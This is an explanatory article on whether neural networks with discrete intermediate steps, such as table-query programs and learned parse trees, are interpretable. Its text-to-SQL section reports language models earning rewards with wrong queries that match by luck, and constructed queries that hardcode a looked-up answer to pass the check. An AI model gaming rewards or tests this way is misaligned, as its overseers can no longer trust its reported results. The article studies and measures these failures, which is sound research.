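# Do Explicit Discrete Intermediate Steps Make Neural Networks Interpretable?

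## The claim that a network can be made to show its steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure tunes them until the function gives good outputs on a set of examples. Most networks in use are end-to-end networks, which developers train only to map inputs to outputs, without requiring any internal variable to take a form that a person could read. The network computes its output through long lists of real numbers, and nobody decided in advance what any entry should stand for. A doctor who wonders why a network classed a scan as cancerous therefore cannot find out by looking at these numbers.

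Some researchers build networks with an intermediate stage that passes on only discrete symbols, such as a short program, a parse tree (a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases), a list of yes-or-no attributes, or a written argument. The network first produces the symbols and then uses them to compute its answer. Researchers call these designs neurosymbolic because they combine neural learning with the explicit symbols of older artificial intelligence. Their designers say that people can read and check the symbols as steps of reasoning. Whether they can depends on what the symbols mean, whether they fit the structure of the task, and whether the answer is really based on them.

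The idea comes from pipelines, in which a separately trained parser analyses a sentence and a later component uses the result. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) points out that pipelines are transparent because anyone can inspect the parse. But the parser's mistakes reach the later component uncorrected, and end-to-end networks came to rival and even outperform pipelines. Networks with discrete intermediate steps are meant to combine the benefits of both approaches by training the two parts together.

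### Two stages and two rules

Write $x$ for the input, $z$ for the symbols and $y$ for the output. The first stage is a neural network that gives every possible $z$ a probability $p(z \mid x)$. The second stage turns $z$ into an answer. If the second stage works from $z$ alone, the whole system computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z)\, p(z \mid x).$$

Here $z$ is a discrete latent variable. It is discrete because it takes one of a finite set of values, and latent because the training data do not contain it. An intermediate step consists of one or more of these variables between the input and the output.

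Liu, Lu and Mou (2023) state the claim for this architecture unusually clearly in *Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches*. They define reasoning as "providing intermediate thinking steps for drawing a conclusion". Their first design rule is that the symbols must play a key part in the final task. Their second is that there must be no direct path, meaning that information from the input can reach the output only through the symbols. They argue that a model built this way has to do meaningful intermediate reasoning to get the task right, so training it to get the task right will produce meaningful symbols.

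They add the condition that the model should learn under weak supervision, meaning from final answers only, with no labels for the steps. They write that if people supplied the steps, the system would degrade to multi-task learning (training one network to produce several outputs) and become a black box again.

Part of this argument is practical and hard to dispute. Few people can write out the correct database command for thousands of questions, whereas answers are easy to collect. The rest seems weaker. Under the rule against direct paths, the answer would still depend on the steps if they were labelled; predicting the steps and predicting the answer can become separate tasks only where some other route connects input to output. The mapping from $x$ to $z$ is also an ordinary opaque network with or without labels. Leaving the labels out has a drawback too, because nothing in training then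 ties a symbol to its name. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how symbols acquire wrong meanings, describes labelling the symbols as the most direct way to secure the intended meanings, though expensive and not always sufficient. Sensible steps that emerge under weak supervision are a more interesting result than steps copied from labels, but there is less reason to expect them.

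### Training through a discrete choice

Developers train networks by gradient descent. They measure the error of the output, calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would alter that error, and move every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The calculation runs backwards through the network, multiplying derivatives layer by layer. A discrete choice breaks this calculation, as Niculae and colleagues show with a single binary variable. Suppose the first stage computes a score $s$, and $z$ is 1 if $s$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Raising $s$ from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves $z$ at 1. The slope of $z$ is zero everywhere except at $s = 0$, where $z$ jumps and the slope is undefined. A zero slope makes the whole product of derivatives zero, so no correction reaches the first stage.

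If $z$ has few possible values, developers can avoid the difficulty by running the second stage on every value and computing the sum above exactly. This works because the probabilities change smoothly even though the symbols do not. Three binary symbols, for example, require eight runs. The number of possible programs or trees grows exponentially with their size, so developers need another method for those.

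REINFORCE samples discrete choices and makes those that earned a high reward more likely. Let $R(z)$ be the reward, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the first stage. Because the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R(z)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\left[R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\right].$$

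The right-hand side is an average, so we can estimate it from a few samples of $z$. Training runs the second stage on each sample and shifts the parameters to make those with higher rewards more likely. The second stage needs no derivative. This matters if it is ordinary software such as a compiler, which, as Niculae and colleagues note, cannot interpolate between two programs. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. The usual remedy is to replace $R(z)$ with $R(z) - b$, where the baseline $b$ is typically a running average of past rewards. This reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average, and Niculae and colleagues advise never using the method without it or some similarly simple correction.

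Starting the training is even harder. Liu and colleagues consider questions about a table of ten rows and ten columns that can be answered by a four-step program, where each step combines one of six operators with one of ten columns. A random program is the right one with probability $1/(6^4 \cdot 10^4)$, or about $7.7 \times 10^{-8}$, while a random answer is right 1% of the time. Because the reward depends only on the answer, on those figures an untrained model would collect about 130,000 rewards for each one it earned with the correct program.

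Another method, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, makes a hard choice but borrows the gradient of a smooth approximation to it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from an older trick for sampling. Suppose there are $k$ options with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$. Add to each $\log \pi_i$ a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution and take the option with the largest total; option $i$ then comes up with probability exactly $\pi_i$. The remaining obstacle is the operation "take the largest", and a smooth formula can stand in for it:

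$$\tilde z_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, one of these numbers approaches 1 and the others approach 0. The straight-through version sends the hard choice forward to the second stage and uses the derivative of $\tilde z$ for the backward pass. The second stage therefore always receives a discrete symbol, but the gradient belongs to a slightly different network from the one that ran. Lowering the temperature narrows that gap but makes the gradient noisier, a trade-off that *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) still describes. In one of the original experiments, a network with ten-way symbols had to fill in the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The error (negative log-likelihood) was 59.7 with this method and 73.1 with REINFORCE. The method requires a differentiable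 second stage, so that stage can't be a program interpreter.

Making a hard choice in the forward pass also matters for readability. If developers passed $\tilde z$ to the second stage instead, a symbol with the value 0.83 could carry extra information in its decimals, which is one form of leakage. Niculae and colleagues report a comparison by Mihaylova and colleagues on a task with known true symbols. Soft and straight-through methods reached similar accuracy on the final task, but the soft methods were worse at recovering the true symbols.

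Liu and colleagues deal with the cold start by pretraining from a continuous model. They first train a network without discrete choices, using no labels for the steps, and read rough steps off it. They then train the discrete model to reproduce those steps by supervised learning, and afterwards improve it with REINFORCE or straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. For table questions, the rough steps come from attention weights, which indicate how heavily the continuous network draws on each column. For parse trees, they come from a network trained to predict the next word. The rough steps contain errors, but after training on them the discrete model produces correct steps often enough to earn rewards. This can only work if the continuous network already holds something close to the steps, and Liu and colleagues say their continuous table reader has "some (imperfect) symbolic interpretation". The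 contrast between opaque and symbolic networks is therefore less sharp than the case for the architecture suggests.

### Where the symbols do their work

Designers apply the rule against direct paths with varying strictness. In the strictest designs, $y$ depends on $z$ alone. For example, a network might reduce a photograph of a bird to a list of attributes, then name the species from the list without access to the photograph. Any information about the photograph that affects the answer must then be in the list, though not necessarily under the right label.

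A program for a table question cannot work like that, because it needs the table to produce an answer. The second stage therefore applies $z$ to the input by fixed operations. The symbols might mean "find the row with the largest area, then return its duration", and an interpreter written by programmers carries this out. Information from the table reaches the answer only in the way the program specifies, and the code defines what each operator means. Anyone who knows the operators can redo the calculation by hand, but the reason the first stage produced this program and not another remains hidden.

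The discrete step $z$ may explain less of the answer when the second stage applies it to the input by learned operations. In the parsing system of Liu and colleagues, $z$ is a tree over the words of a sentence. The tree fixes the order in which a Tree-LSTM, a network that merges the vectors of two neighbouring words or phrases into one, combines the sentence into a single vector for a classifier. The merging function is learned, and every word reaches the classifier whatever the tree. So although the tree looks like an analysis of the sentence, it may hardly affect the answer if the merging function can preserve what the classifier needs in any order. The answer is then computed in vectors nobody can read. RULER, another of their systems, rewrites sentences by learned rules and departs further from the principle. Its generator receives the original sentence alongside the rule's output, so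 information can bypass the rule, and it produces a paraphrase even when no rule matches.

### Why the route does not fix the meaning

A network that fully satisfies both design rules and computes $y$ from $z$ alone can still have symbols that mean something other than their names. Suppose the first stage of an animal photograph classifier outputs "striped" or "spotted", and the second stage has learned to turn "striped" into *zebra* and "spotted" into *leopard*. If the two symbols are swapped in both stages, striped coats produce "spotted" and "spotted" produces *zebra*, so every photograph receives the same answer as before.

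The general argument takes one line. Let $f$ be the first stage, $g$ the second, and $\sigma$ any reordering of the symbols. Replace $f$ with $\sigma \circ f$ and $g$ with $g \circ \sigma^{-1}$. Then

$$(g \circ \sigma^{-1})\big((\sigma \circ f)(x)\big) = g(f(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The two networks give the same answer on every input, so they cannot be distinguished by any number of questions and answers. With ten symbols there are $10!$, or about 3.6 million, such networks, and every symbol has its intended name in only one of them.

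Theorists who study the recovery of hidden variables regard this ambiguity as unavoidable and mostly harmless. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) calls recovery up to a reordering the gold standard. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, likewise count a model as having the intended meanings if its symbols match the real properties after reordering and reversible relabelling, provided the second stage undoes the change. Someone with labelled examples can then find the best match between symbols and properties and rename the symbols. Until someone does this, the displayed names are not evidence of what the symbols mean.

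Renaming cannot repair every mismatch. Bortolotti and colleagues consider the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. A first stage that reports only whether each digit is odd gets every answer right, but renaming its outputs cannot recover the difference between a 3 and a 7. With the digits restricted to 0 to 4, the researchers count 64 wrong solutions of this general sort if the designers fix the second stage in advance, and about 100,000 if the network learns it. Fixing the second stage helps because it then cannot change to compensate for swapped symbols. Wrong meanings survive only where the fixed rules treat different symbols alike. For example, a rule to stop for pedestrians or red lights gives the same result when the network confuses the two. These errors are called reasoning shortcuts, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic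 Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to sharpen this widely used distinction. For displayed steps to be faithful, the answer must depend on them, and they must mean what a reader takes them to mean. The swapped animal classifier fully meets the first condition but fails the second.

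An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. A separate text generator trained on human explanations will write persuasive reasons for any decision, with no guarantee that those reasons influenced it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such reasons next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes them for the model's own. For that judge, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. The two qualities may still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them across language models on two datasets, using another language model to rate plausibility, but the sample was small and the paper urges caution.

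Jacovi and Goldberg apply the distinction to networks that their designers call inherently interpretable. They write that this description is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Attention weights were also considered inherently interpretable until several groups produced evidence against it. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful on all inputs, and would rather ask how faithful it is for particular tasks and inputs.

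### Four ways to test the steps

The most common test compares the steps with a reference structure: the program, tree or set of labels that people regard as correct for the task. Precision is the share of the model's items that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's items that the model found. The F1 score combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

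If a parser proposes eight phrases and six of them are among the ten in a linguist's tree, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. Symbols without names have to be matched to the reference labels before scoring. Comparing symbols with reference labels reveals errors that accuracy hides. For example, the table reader of Liu and colleagues, when trained by REINFORCE alone, answered 75.8% of questions correctly but found the correct program for only 49.5%. A high score shows that the symbols correspond to something people recognise, but not that the answer depends on them. The answer may also depend on symbols that score low, since a model may rely entirely on a structure that no linguist would draw. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning by the researcher Camburu against confusing a faithful explanation with the correct argument for the task. Jacovi and Goldberg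 would keep human labels out of any measurement of faithfulness for the same reason, since an explanation of a wrong answer ought to look wrong.

Researchers can measure self-agreement without reference structures by training the same model several times from different random starts and comparing the structures it learns, often with F1 between pairs of runs. If the structures differ widely while accuracy stays the same, the task does not determine them, and there is little reason to read any one of them as the reasoning the task requires. Agreement is harder to interpret. Marconato and colleagues explain that when only the intended meanings can solve a task, models that solve it perfectly must agree. But runs may also agree because they all learned the same wrong structure, such as one that always groups words from the right-hand end of a sentence. Researchers also have to allow for reordering,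 because two runs that differ only in order will otherwise appear to disagree.

An intervention changes a step by hand and records the effect on the output. If replacing the learned tree with a random one leaves the answers unchanged, the answers did not depend on the learned tree. Interventions also expose the swapped classifier, which displays "spotted" for a photograph of a zebra. When a user corrects this to "striped", the answer changes to *leopard*. The test is less informative with a fixed interpreter, because the answer depends on the program by construction. More generally, a hand-edited combination of symbols may never have occurred in the second stage's training, in which case the response is weak evidence about normal operation. The method also tests only the path from $z$ to $y$, so it cannot detect when a symbol with the right effect on the answer appears on the wrong inputs.

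The remaining test is whether people can use the steps. In forward simulation, participants see the input and the explanation, without access to the model, and predict its output. In other studies they try to tell when the model is wrong, which is close to what designers promise when they say that people can check the reasoning. Success at this shows that the steps are useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case in which it would not show that they are faithful. A system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had no connection with how the system worked. Predicting the model's own output, right or wrong, comes closer to testing faithfulness. It is most informative on inputs where the model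 errs, because on the others a participant who knows the subject can ignore the steps and give the correct answer.

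## Programs for answering questions about tables

The claim has a good chance of being true for questions about tables, because an interpreter with fixed code determines what each symbol means. This rules out swapped labels like those of the animal classifier. Other designs use learned modules instead of fixed code. It is still uncertain whether the network writes the right program for each question. Mou, Lu and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Coupling Distributed and Symbolic Execution for Natural Language Queries*, using the table reader that Liu and colleagues later used to illustrate their approach. Their results are the strongest evidence that a network can learn correct steps from answers alone.

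### Six operators and ten columns

Mou and colleagues illustrate the task with a table of Olympic Games, filled with made-up figures. Four of its columns are:

| City | Year | Duration | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2000 | 30 | 200 |
| Athens | 2004 | 20 | 250 |
| Beijing | 2008 | 25 | 350 |
| London | 2012 | 35 | 300 |
| Rio | 2016 | 40 | 200 |

To find out how long the game in the largest host country lasted, a person would look for the largest number under Area and read off the duration in that row. The program has the same two steps: `argmax` on Area, which leaves the Beijing row, and `select_value` on Duration, which returns 25. Every step combines one column with one of six operators:

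- `select_row` keeps the row whose value in the column appears in the question.
- `argmin` and `argmax` keep the row with the smallest or largest value, out of those still selected.
- `less_than` and `greater_than` keep the rows whose value is below or above that of the row selected before.
- `select_value` returns the selected row's value in the column.

A further symbol ends the program. A harder question asks for the duration of the last game whose host country was smaller than the one with a GDP of 250. It takes four steps:

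1. `select_row` on GDP finds the row with the value 250.
2. `less_than` on country size keeps the games in smaller countries.
3. `argmax` on Year keeps the latest of these.
4. `select_value` on Duration returns the answer.

Between steps, the interpreter stores one bit per row that records whether the row is still selected, so a reader can inspect the selected rows as well as the program.

Two small recurrent networks, which update a list of numbers at every step, write the program. One picks the operators and the other the columns. An encoder first turns the question into a vector $q$, which serves as the starting state $h_0$. At step $t$ the operator network computes

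$$h_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W h_{t-1}), \qquad p_t(i) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot h_t)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h_t)},$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, $W$ and $w_i$ are learned, and $p_t(i)$ is the probability of operator $i$. The column network has the same form, with a vector for each column's name in place of $w_i$. Neither network sees the cells of the table or the results of earlier steps. The cells can therefore influence the answer only through the interpreter. The interpreter does go back to the question in `select_row`, to find the value mentioned there, but it uses a fixed matching rule that a reader can repeat.

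### A head start from a continuous network

As calculated earlier, a random four-step program has a chance of only about $7.7 \times 10^{-8}$ of being the right one. There are only 3,600 two-step programs, so REINFORCE can find the right program by chance for an easy question but hardly ever for a hard one.

For the continuous network that gives the symbolic model a head start, Mou and colleagues adapted the design that Yin, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Enquirer*, proposed for the same task. At each step this network gives every column $j$ a weight $a_j$, with the weights adding up to 1, and blends the cells of each row $i$ accordingly:

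$$\bar c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{10} a_j\, c_{ij}.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is a vector that represents one cell. The network then updates a vector for each row, and its last layer picks a cell as the answer. Gradient descent trains the network on answers alone. The researchers noticed that the column with the most weight was generally the one a correct program would use at that step, so they used these columns as labels for the symbolic model's column network. At best, about 70% of the labels were correct. They trained the column network on them for 40 passes through the data, then switched to REINFORCE.

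The operator network got no such help, and almost every answer was still wrong right after pretraining. But once the columns are right, only $6^4 = 1{,}296$ operator sequences remain to try, and accuracy rose sharply within a few passes of REINFORCE. The researchers also tried to make the continuous network's choice of rows readable by adding a gate to mark each row as in or out. The gates made little sense to a reader and performance fell, which left only the column choices to copy.

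### Right answers from wrong programs

The test data came from a generator built by Yin and colleagues. It fills tables of ten rows and ten columns and writes questions from templates, each with its correct program. Mou and colleagues trained on 25,000 tables and questions, using only the answers, and kept the programs for scoring. They trained the symbolic models from three random starts and reported the run that did best on separate validation data. A program counted as correct only if every operator and column was right. The table shows the percentages of correct answers and programs on 10,000 test questions.

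| Question type | REINFORCE alone: answers | REINFORCE alone: programs | With pretraining: answers | With pretraining: programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectWhere | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Superlative | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WhereSuperlative | 51.9 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 91.0 |
| NestQuery | 52.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 75.8 | 49.5 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

With pretraining, the symbolic model found nearly all the programs and beat the continuous network used to pretrain it, which answered 84.0% of questions correctly. When the researchers retrained the continuous network using the symbolic model's column choices as labels, its accuracy rose to 96.5%, about the same as with the true steps as labels (96.4%).

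These figures for REINFORCE alone come from the best of three runs, so they overstate its performance. One of the other runs still produced almost no correct programs after 2,000 passes through the data. On the two harder question types, the best run learned the last one or two steps of the program but got the early ones wrong, yet it answered about half the questions correctly.

The table of games shows how this can happen. Consider a question asking for the duration of the last game in a country smaller than Beijing's. The correct program keeps Sydney, Athens, London and Rio, picks Rio as the latest and returns 40. A network that has learned only the final steps might instead keep the games held after Beijing's. That leaves London and Rio, so the answer is still 40. If the question is about countries larger than Athens's, the same mistake gives 40, but the correct answer is 35. Mou and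 colleagues put the chance of a lucky answer at about half, because a wrong filter may or may not keep the row that holds the answer. This estimate is rough, since that row must also rank first among the rows kept, but it fits the scores.

About a third of the correct answers from REINFORCE alone therefore came from wrong programs, which could not be identified from the answers. Correct answers do not guarantee correct steps, even with a fixed interpreter and no direct path. Pretraining narrows the gap but does not close it. On WhereSuperlative questions, 9% of the programs differed from the reference, although 99.9% of the answers were right. Some of these differences may be harmless, because the scoring also penalises programs that reach the answer in another valid way.

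The experiment also made it unusually easy for the model to learn correct steps. The researchers chose operators that covered every type of question in the data, so a correct program of at most four steps always existed. During training, they also gave the model the number of steps each question needed. The questions came from templates, so their wording varied far less than the wording of real users' questions.

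### Spurious programs

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied 14,152 questions that crowd workers had written about 1,679 Wikipedia tables. The two researchers tried to write correct programs by hand for 300 of the questions, using a much richer query language, and succeeded for 84%. Some of the others required knowledge that no table contains, such as the fact that reaching a quarter-final is better than reaching the round of 16.

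A richer language can express more questions, but it also contains more spurious programs, which give the right answer on a particular table without expressing what the question means. For example, one table lists an athlete's results by year, and the question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The athlete came first in Finland in 2003, in 46.69 seconds, and in Thailand in 2007, in a relay that took 182.05 seconds. The correct program takes the later of the two and returns Thailand. A spurious program takes the slower of the two and also returns Thailand. Another takes the year in the table's last row, 2008, subtracts one, and returns the venue for 2007.

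Spurious programs far outnumber correct ones. Pasupat and Liang found about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer. For the questions they annotated, only about 3,000 on average were correct, and most of those were trivial variants of one another. To identify the spurious ones, they shuffled the values in each column to make fictitious tables. In one of these, the two first-place finishes are in Germany in 2003, with the slower time, and in China in 2005. The correct program now returns China, and the first spurious one returns Germany. Pasupat and Liang asked crowd workers for the answers on five such tables per question, and these answers ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs. Because workers sometimes made mistakes, their answers also eliminated every program for 11.3% of the questions.

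*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) studied short instructions about small scenes. In one example, a man in a yellow hat moves to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program is `move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`, but `move(hasShirt(red), 1)`, which moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1, produces the same final scene. A model rewarded for the second program learns that "yellow hat" means a red shirt. On average, the paper found at least 1,600 programs per example that led to the right scene, almost all of them spurious.

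REINFORCE samples programs in proportion to their current probability, so a program that starts out more probable earns more rewards and becomes more probable still. Short programs start out more probable because every additional choice lowers a program's probability. Guu and colleagues give an example in which a short spurious program is initially about 100 times as likely as the correct one. Even if the gradient were calculated exactly, 99% of it would then go toward making the spurious program more likely. Mou and colleagues' pretraining helps because it makes the model more likely to choose the right columns before training with REINFORCE begins.

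Consistency across examples, however, favors correct programs, and weak supervision would hardly work without it. The correct programs for the many examples that mention a yellow hat all contain `hasHat(yellow)`, whereas the spurious programs differ from scene to scene and their effects on the parameters tend to cancel out. These effects don't cancel out when one wrong strategy works across many scenes. A model that Guu and colleagues trained with a standard search method assigned a probability of 0.887 to a spurious program that picked out a man by his place in the row, although the instruction described his clothes. On new scenes, this model always identified people by position. Adding randomness to the search and spreading the credit more evenly over all programs with the right outcome raised accuracy on five-instruction scenes from 32.5% to 46.2%.

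### Database queries written by language models

Language models now write such programs for real databases, usually in the query language SQL. The standard test runs the model's query and a human-written reference query on one database and marks the model's query correct if the results match. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, show that this test can accept a wrong query. When they asked how many distinct customers had bought a grocery product in 2025, their model counted orders instead of customers. Each buyer in the database had placed exactly one order, so both counts were 10. On an altered copy of the database, the right answer was 12, but the model's query returned 15.

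Several groups have measured how often queries pass by such luck, by running them on further databases, as Pasupat and Liang did:

- Rai and colleagues reran the output of eight published systems on Spider, a widely used benchmark. Between 8.1% and 14.9% of the queries marked correct failed on at least one other database.
- Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, generated new databases to suit each question. The measured performance of ten models fell by 3–14%.
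- Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, used a formal solver to search for a database on which the two queries differ. They tested ten systems on BIRD, a harder benchmark, and the best system's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.8%. The solver had separated 207 of its queries from the reference, about 19% of those that had passed.

These figures overstate the models' errors because, when two queries give different results on a database, either one may be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences by hand. The model was at fault in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%; in most of the rest, the reference query was wrong. Similarly, an expert audit by Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found mistakes in the question, the background facts or the query in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of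 BIRD. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, had an AI reviewer sort the Spider answers that pass on one database but fail on several, and it also judged 26% to be real errors. If the model is at fault in about a quarter of the failures, roughly 2–5% of the queries marked correct on these benchmarks are right by luck. This estimate is rough because it combines different systems, a small sample and labels from an AI.

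Agreement on many databases does not prove that a query is correct either. Liu, Qiao and colleagues also asked two SQL experts to judge answers from two models without telling them the test results. The experts considered 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers wrong even though the query had matched the reference on every test database. This is unlikely to be luck. The reference query probably reflects the same misreading of the question as the model's query in many of these cases.

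Luck seems to play a larger part during training. For *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) first had experts correct 2,500 training examples, which removed many of the faulty reference queries. They then trained the language model Kimi-K2.6 by rewarding queries that returned the same results as the reference. A formal checker found that on average 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference, and this share did not fall as the model improved. One rewarded query averaged the prices of single items when the question was about whole orders, and its result matched only because each of the customer's orders happened to contain one item. Some of the other differences may show up only in databases that no real organisation would have, so the share of real errors is probably lower than a third.

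Zhu and Choi then reduced the reward for queries that the checker had refuted, and penalised the model for ignoring background facts. Their model scored 93.0% on a corrected version of BIRD, level with the human score of 92.96%. Rai and colleagues similarly changed the reward for a much smaller model, so that a query's results had to match on hidden copies of the database as well. On their own test questions, the model did no better than with the ordinary reward, and results varied widely between random starts. They suggest that queries which matched by luck were too rare for the change to matter, because the two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of attempts.

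Many of these models can also explore the database before they write the final query. Unlike in the design of Mou and colleagues, a model can therefore look up the answer directly and write it into the query as a constant, so that the query shows no steps. Rai and colleagues constructed 1,302 such queries. The ordinary test accepted them all, but testing on the hidden copies exposed them. The problem may be rare in practice, since the researchers found no case among 48 wrong attempts by their own models.

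A person who knows SQL can see from a query that it counts orders instead of customers, but no one could see this in the vectors of a continuous network. Finding such errors is still difficult. Annotators worked independently on BIRD and experts reviewed the results, but more than half of the examples that Jin and Zhu audited contained mistakes. When Zhu and Choi's experts corrected examples of this kind, 16.2% of their first corrections failed a second expert's check.

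## Parse trees learned from sentence classification

In the table reader, fixed code applies the program, so every operator keeps its meaning. When a network learns parse trees from a classification task, it also learns the function that merges the words, so no fixed code defines what a merge does. Researchers call this latent tree learning because the training data contain no trees. The networks often classify sentences well, but their trees rarely resemble those a linguist would draw.

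### Two trees for one sentence

A constituent is a group of neighbouring words that form a unit of meaning. A constituency tree shows how small constituents combine into larger ones until one covers the whole sentence. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, show why the grouping matters with a sentence that has two readings:

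- I (saw (the (man (with (the telescope))))): the man has the telescope.
- I ((saw (the man)) (with (the telescope))): the speaker looks through the telescope.

Both trees are binary, meaning every constituent has exactly two parts. Excluding the whole sentence, each tree has five constituents, three of which appear in both. The F1 between these two correct trees is therefore 60, on the 0-to-100 scale that parsing researchers usually use. A seven-word sentence has 132 possible binary trees. The brackets have no names, so a network can't swap them as the animal classifier swapped its labels, and a reader only has to check whether the groups are right.

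### Merging neighbours step by step

The usual training task is natural language inference, in which the model predicts whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing music". Williams and colleagues trained on just under a million such pairs from the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, each labeled only with the relation between its sentences.

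They studied two models. ST-Gumbel, which Choi and colleagues designed, starts with one vector per word and merges two neighbours at a time. For "the cat sat down" it works as follows:

1. A Tree-LSTM computes a candidate vector for each pair of neighbours: "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat down".
2. The model scores the three candidates and picks one, say "the cat". This vector replaces the two words, and the others stay as they are.
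3. The model computes candidates for the pairs that remain, "the cat sat" and "sat down", and picks again.
4. When only two vectors are left, it merges them into a vector for the whole sentence.

If $h_i$ is the candidate for the $i$-th pair and $q$ is a learned vector, the model picks that pair with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot h_j)}.$$

A classifier then compares the two sentence vectors. The classifier's error is the only training signal, and straight-through Gumbel-Softmax passes it back through the discrete choices.

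The second model, RL-SPINN, comes from Yogatama and colleagues. It reads from left to right and at each step either places the next word on a stack or merges the top two items. It learns these decisions with REINFORCE.

In both models the words themselves reach the classifier through the Tree-LSTM. This function gives each merged phrase a memory

$$c = f_l \odot c_l + f_r \odot c_r + i \odot z,$$

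where $c_l$ and $c_r$ are the memories of the left and right parts, $z$ is new content, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The gates $f_l$, $f_r$ and $i$ hold numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from both parts. When a gate is close to 1, the old content passes upward almost unchanged. A word can therefore survive a merge with an unsuitable neighbour and still affect the answer. In the versions compared below, both models also run a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions before the first merge, so each word's vector already contains information about its context that owes nothing to the tree.

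### Good answers from unrecognisable trees

Williams and colleagues compared each model with a version that had the same kind of composition function but learned to parse from the output of the Stanford Parser, a conventional parser trained on human annotations. They also tested models that were given random trees, balanced trees or the Stanford Parser's trees instead of learning to parse. The reference trees were the hand-annotated ones in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The table gives accuracy on MultiNLI for the best of five runs, and the other figures are averages.

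| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 against the Penn Treebank | Self-agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| Its parser-trained twin | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Its parser-trained twin | 66.9 | 53.4 | 71.5 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2 | 21.3 | 100.0 |
| Stanford Parser trees | 68.2 | – | – |
| LSTM without a tree | 69.1 | – | – |

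ST-Gumbel did better on the task than its counterpart, but its trees matched the treebank slightly less well than random trees did. Different runs of ST-Gumbel also did not find roughly the same grammar, with a self-agreement of 49.9. Williams and colleagues reason that they should have if the model had discovered a grammar that suits the task better than the linguists' grammar.

The runs did share some patterns. They grouped the first two words of a sentence 77.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random trees. This works for "the cat" but also produces groups such as "Kings frequently". They usually grouped a negation with the next word, which produced "not at" in a sentence where "at" belonged with "all". One tree contained the group "the students acted with", in a sentence about students who reacted with horror. Anyone who read these trees as steps of reasoning would have to find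 a meaning for each such group.

RL-SPINN was far more consistent, but only because it had learned to build left-branching trees, which add one word at a time from the left. Its trees had an F1 of 95.0 against strictly left-branching trees. A model can produce strictly left-branching trees by merging whenever the stack holds two items, so the tree depends only on the sentence's length.

Training doesn't correct this because the choice of tree has little effect on accuracy. Models with random trees came within 0.2 points of models with the Stanford Parser's trees, and an LSTM, which reads word by word without any tree, beat both. ST-Gumbel's lead depended on its preliminary recurrent network. Without that network, it scored 67.5%, while its counterpart scored 67.8%.

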